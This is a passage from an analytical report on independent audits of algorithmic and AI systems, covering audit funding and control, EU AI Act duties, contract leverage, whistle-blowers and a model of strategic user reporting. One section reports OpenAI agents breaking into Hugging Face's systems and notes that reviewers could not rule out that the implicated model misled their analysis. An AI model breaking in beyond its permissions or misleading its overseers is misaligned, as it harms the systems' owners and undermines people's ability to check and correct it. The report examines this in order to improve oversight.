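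Part of the problem is that auditors use a method borrowed from finance. They inspect documents, interview managers and check that a control exists on the day they look. This works reasonably well for a ledger, but a recommendation system may retrain every few days. A platform's own account of its system can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to some test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented. An auditor who relied on such explanations would be counting the system's mistakes as evidence that it works.

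The outside review of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had different weaknesses. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) were unusually open about them in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three worked for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research and took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of access to one of its models for the analysis. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and added one of their seven questions, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

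OpenAI originally gave the reviewers two days and about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. It invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. The reviewers' understanding of the incident changed substantially each time. If the review had ended after two days as planned, they would have published a less accurate account without knowing it.

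The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so AI agents did much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers did not have access to it either.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw. But Wijk and colleagues found the staff helpful and believed the company had set a good precedent. They also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. That statement is worth copying, because an auditor who has seen the original can tell readers whether a blacked-out passage mattered, which they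 cannot judge for themselves.

| | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | The company, through a grant paid in advance | Company and university, by contract | The auditors, except for confidential code, data and manuals |
| Upstart | The company, up to $1.75 million | Company and campaigners, by contract | The monitor, but without specific test results |
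| Digital Services Act | The platform | The law, as the audit firm interprets it | The audit firm, but the platform can remove confidential passages |
| OpenAI review | No fee, free computing | The company and the reviewers, with dates set by the company | The reviewers, but the company could remove anything not public |

Who pays the auditor seems to matter less than who controls the audit. Upstart paid Relman Colfax, but the firm publicly disagreed with Upstart on the most important issue. This was easier because Upstart could not readily dismiss the firm. The OpenAI reviewers took no fee but depended on the company for time, records and permission to publish. Four cases cannot settle the matter, and an audit firm that hopes for next year's contract has more reason to be lenient than a one-off monitor does. Still, someone judging an audit will probably learn more by asking who could dismiss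 the auditor than by asking who paid.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites two critics who worried that friendship could compromise the evaluators' independence as much as money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, said that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays find it harder to criticise the company. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

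Chiodo also argued that auditors need to talk to staff more than they need documents, since an auditor with a million documents can make no more progress than one with none. This suggests a compromise for audits of advice systems, in which the auditors who run the experiments could work inside the company while a colleague who has never met its staff writes the conclusions from the experiment logs. Rotating auditors regularly would also help, though each new one would take time to learn the system.

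### How the EU AI Act splits the work

The EU's AI Act assigns separate duties to providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. An ordinary shopping assistant is not high-risk, but software that ranks job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness generally is, as is medical software that needs outside approval as a medical device.

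| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, checks the training data, writes technical documents and instructions | Appoints trained people to oversee the system |
| During use | Monitors performance across its customers | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Corrects or withdraws the system, reports serious incidents | Stops using the system, informs the provider and the authorities |

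Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score individuals, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using a system. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This could affect a hospital that retrains a supplier's model on its own patients' data, even though the retraining may well improve the advice.

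The division roughly follows who holds which evidence, but it leaves gaps. A provider must keep its technical documents for ten years, while a deployer may delete its logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer. An applicant who learns of a problem a year after being rejected could find that the record of her case is gone, even though the design records still exist. Deployers should keep logs for at least as long as people have to bring a claim. The authorities can demand a provider's documents and data, and can also demand its source code if that evidence and further testing are not enough.

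Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Before relying on one of these duties, a claimant or auditor should confirm which date applies to the system.

### If the developer refuses

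A deployer has the most influence before it signs a contract. A hospital group buying prescribing software can insist on:

- the right to submit its own test cases, and to let an overseer do so
- notice before every update, and a working copy of each old version
- the names of all sponsors and what they paid for
- test results for the models the developer rejected, by group and by product
- the right to switch off a disputed feature and withhold payment if the evidence does not arrive within 30 days

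Hospitals can also write into their contracts the questions that the HTI-5 rule removes, and small hospitals can negotiate together. The final item on the list matters because promises are weak without a penalty for breaking them. Under the Upstart agreement, either side could end the arrangement if the other broke it, but neither could go to court to enforce the promises about testing and recommendations, so when Upstart declined the key recommendation, nobody could use the contract to make it comply.

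If a developer refuses one kind of access, the overseer can ask for another. Goyal and colleagues suggest asking for more data or computing power when a company will not show a model's internals. Their experiments suggest this would work for measuring a gap between groups but not for catching a developer who substitutes answers.

Regulators can sometimes offer legal certainty in return for inspections, which a company may then accept when it would otherwise fight them. In 2020 the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, gave Upstart a letter offering some protection from enforcement. As conditions, Upstart had to announce significant changes to its model before making them, supply regular documentation, test for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, and look for less discriminatory models.

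Where nobody can agree, the overseer needs legal powers. A court can order a developer to hand over contracts and emails and keep them confidential during the case. In the Dutch ruling on Facebook's job adverts, by contrast, an outside test was enough to make Meta responsible for explaining the gap. Powers that depend on narrow definitions are less useful. California requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face did not count, because the definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks outside testing.

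Whistle-blowers can provide information that querying the system will not reveal, such as why a team kept one model and rejected another. In 2021 Frances Haugen released internal Facebook documents showing that the company's recommendation system had amplified divisive posts. The US False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The law can cover medical software that leads Medicare to pay for unnecessary drugs, but it would not usually help an employee whose company steers consumers who are spending their own money.

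A leaked document is only a starting point. An email proposing a bonus for drug A does not show that anyone added the bonus, or that it was still there in version 4.2. The overseer should use the email to decide which patients to test and which files to demand. Even an anonymous tip could save an auditor thousands of queries if it names a product, a date and a clinic.

Users have a few defences of their own. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a person should reveal to a system whose owner wants something different. In its model, the user chooses what data to report, and the system allows for the possibility that the report is not fully truthful when interpreting it. Each side chooses its best response to the other until neither can gain by changing its approach.

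Take a lender whose system gives scores between 0 and 1. Let *w* be the score an applicant would get from the lender if it had all her records, and suppose every value of *w* is equally likely. The applicant would prefer a score of *w* + *b*. She can report only that *w* is "low" or "high", with the boundary at *t*. The lender then gives the average score for that range, which is *t*/2 for low and (1 + *t*)/2 for high. An applicant exactly at the boundary must find the two equally good, so her preferred score has to lie halfway between them:

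$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right), \quad \text{which gives} \quad t = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

If *b* is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the two scores are 0.15 and 0.65. An applicant with a *w* of 0.2 would like a score of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she does best by truthfully reporting "low". If *b* is 0.25 or more, no boundary works, because everyone would report "high" and the lender would learn nothing. So a vague but truthful answer can protect a user when the conflict is modest, but not when it is large. Aryal and colleagues also show that with several characteristics, and a suitably symmetrical spread of applicants, users can influence the system however large the conflict is.

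The method assumes that both sides know how far their interests differ, but a patient who vaguely suspects that a sponsor is involved does not. Changing the data can also be dangerous or illegal. A false statement on a loan application may be fraud, and if a patient leaves out her kidney disease, the software may recommend a drug that harms her. The method makes more sense for a shopper, who can reasonably give an assistant a price range instead of the most she would pay.
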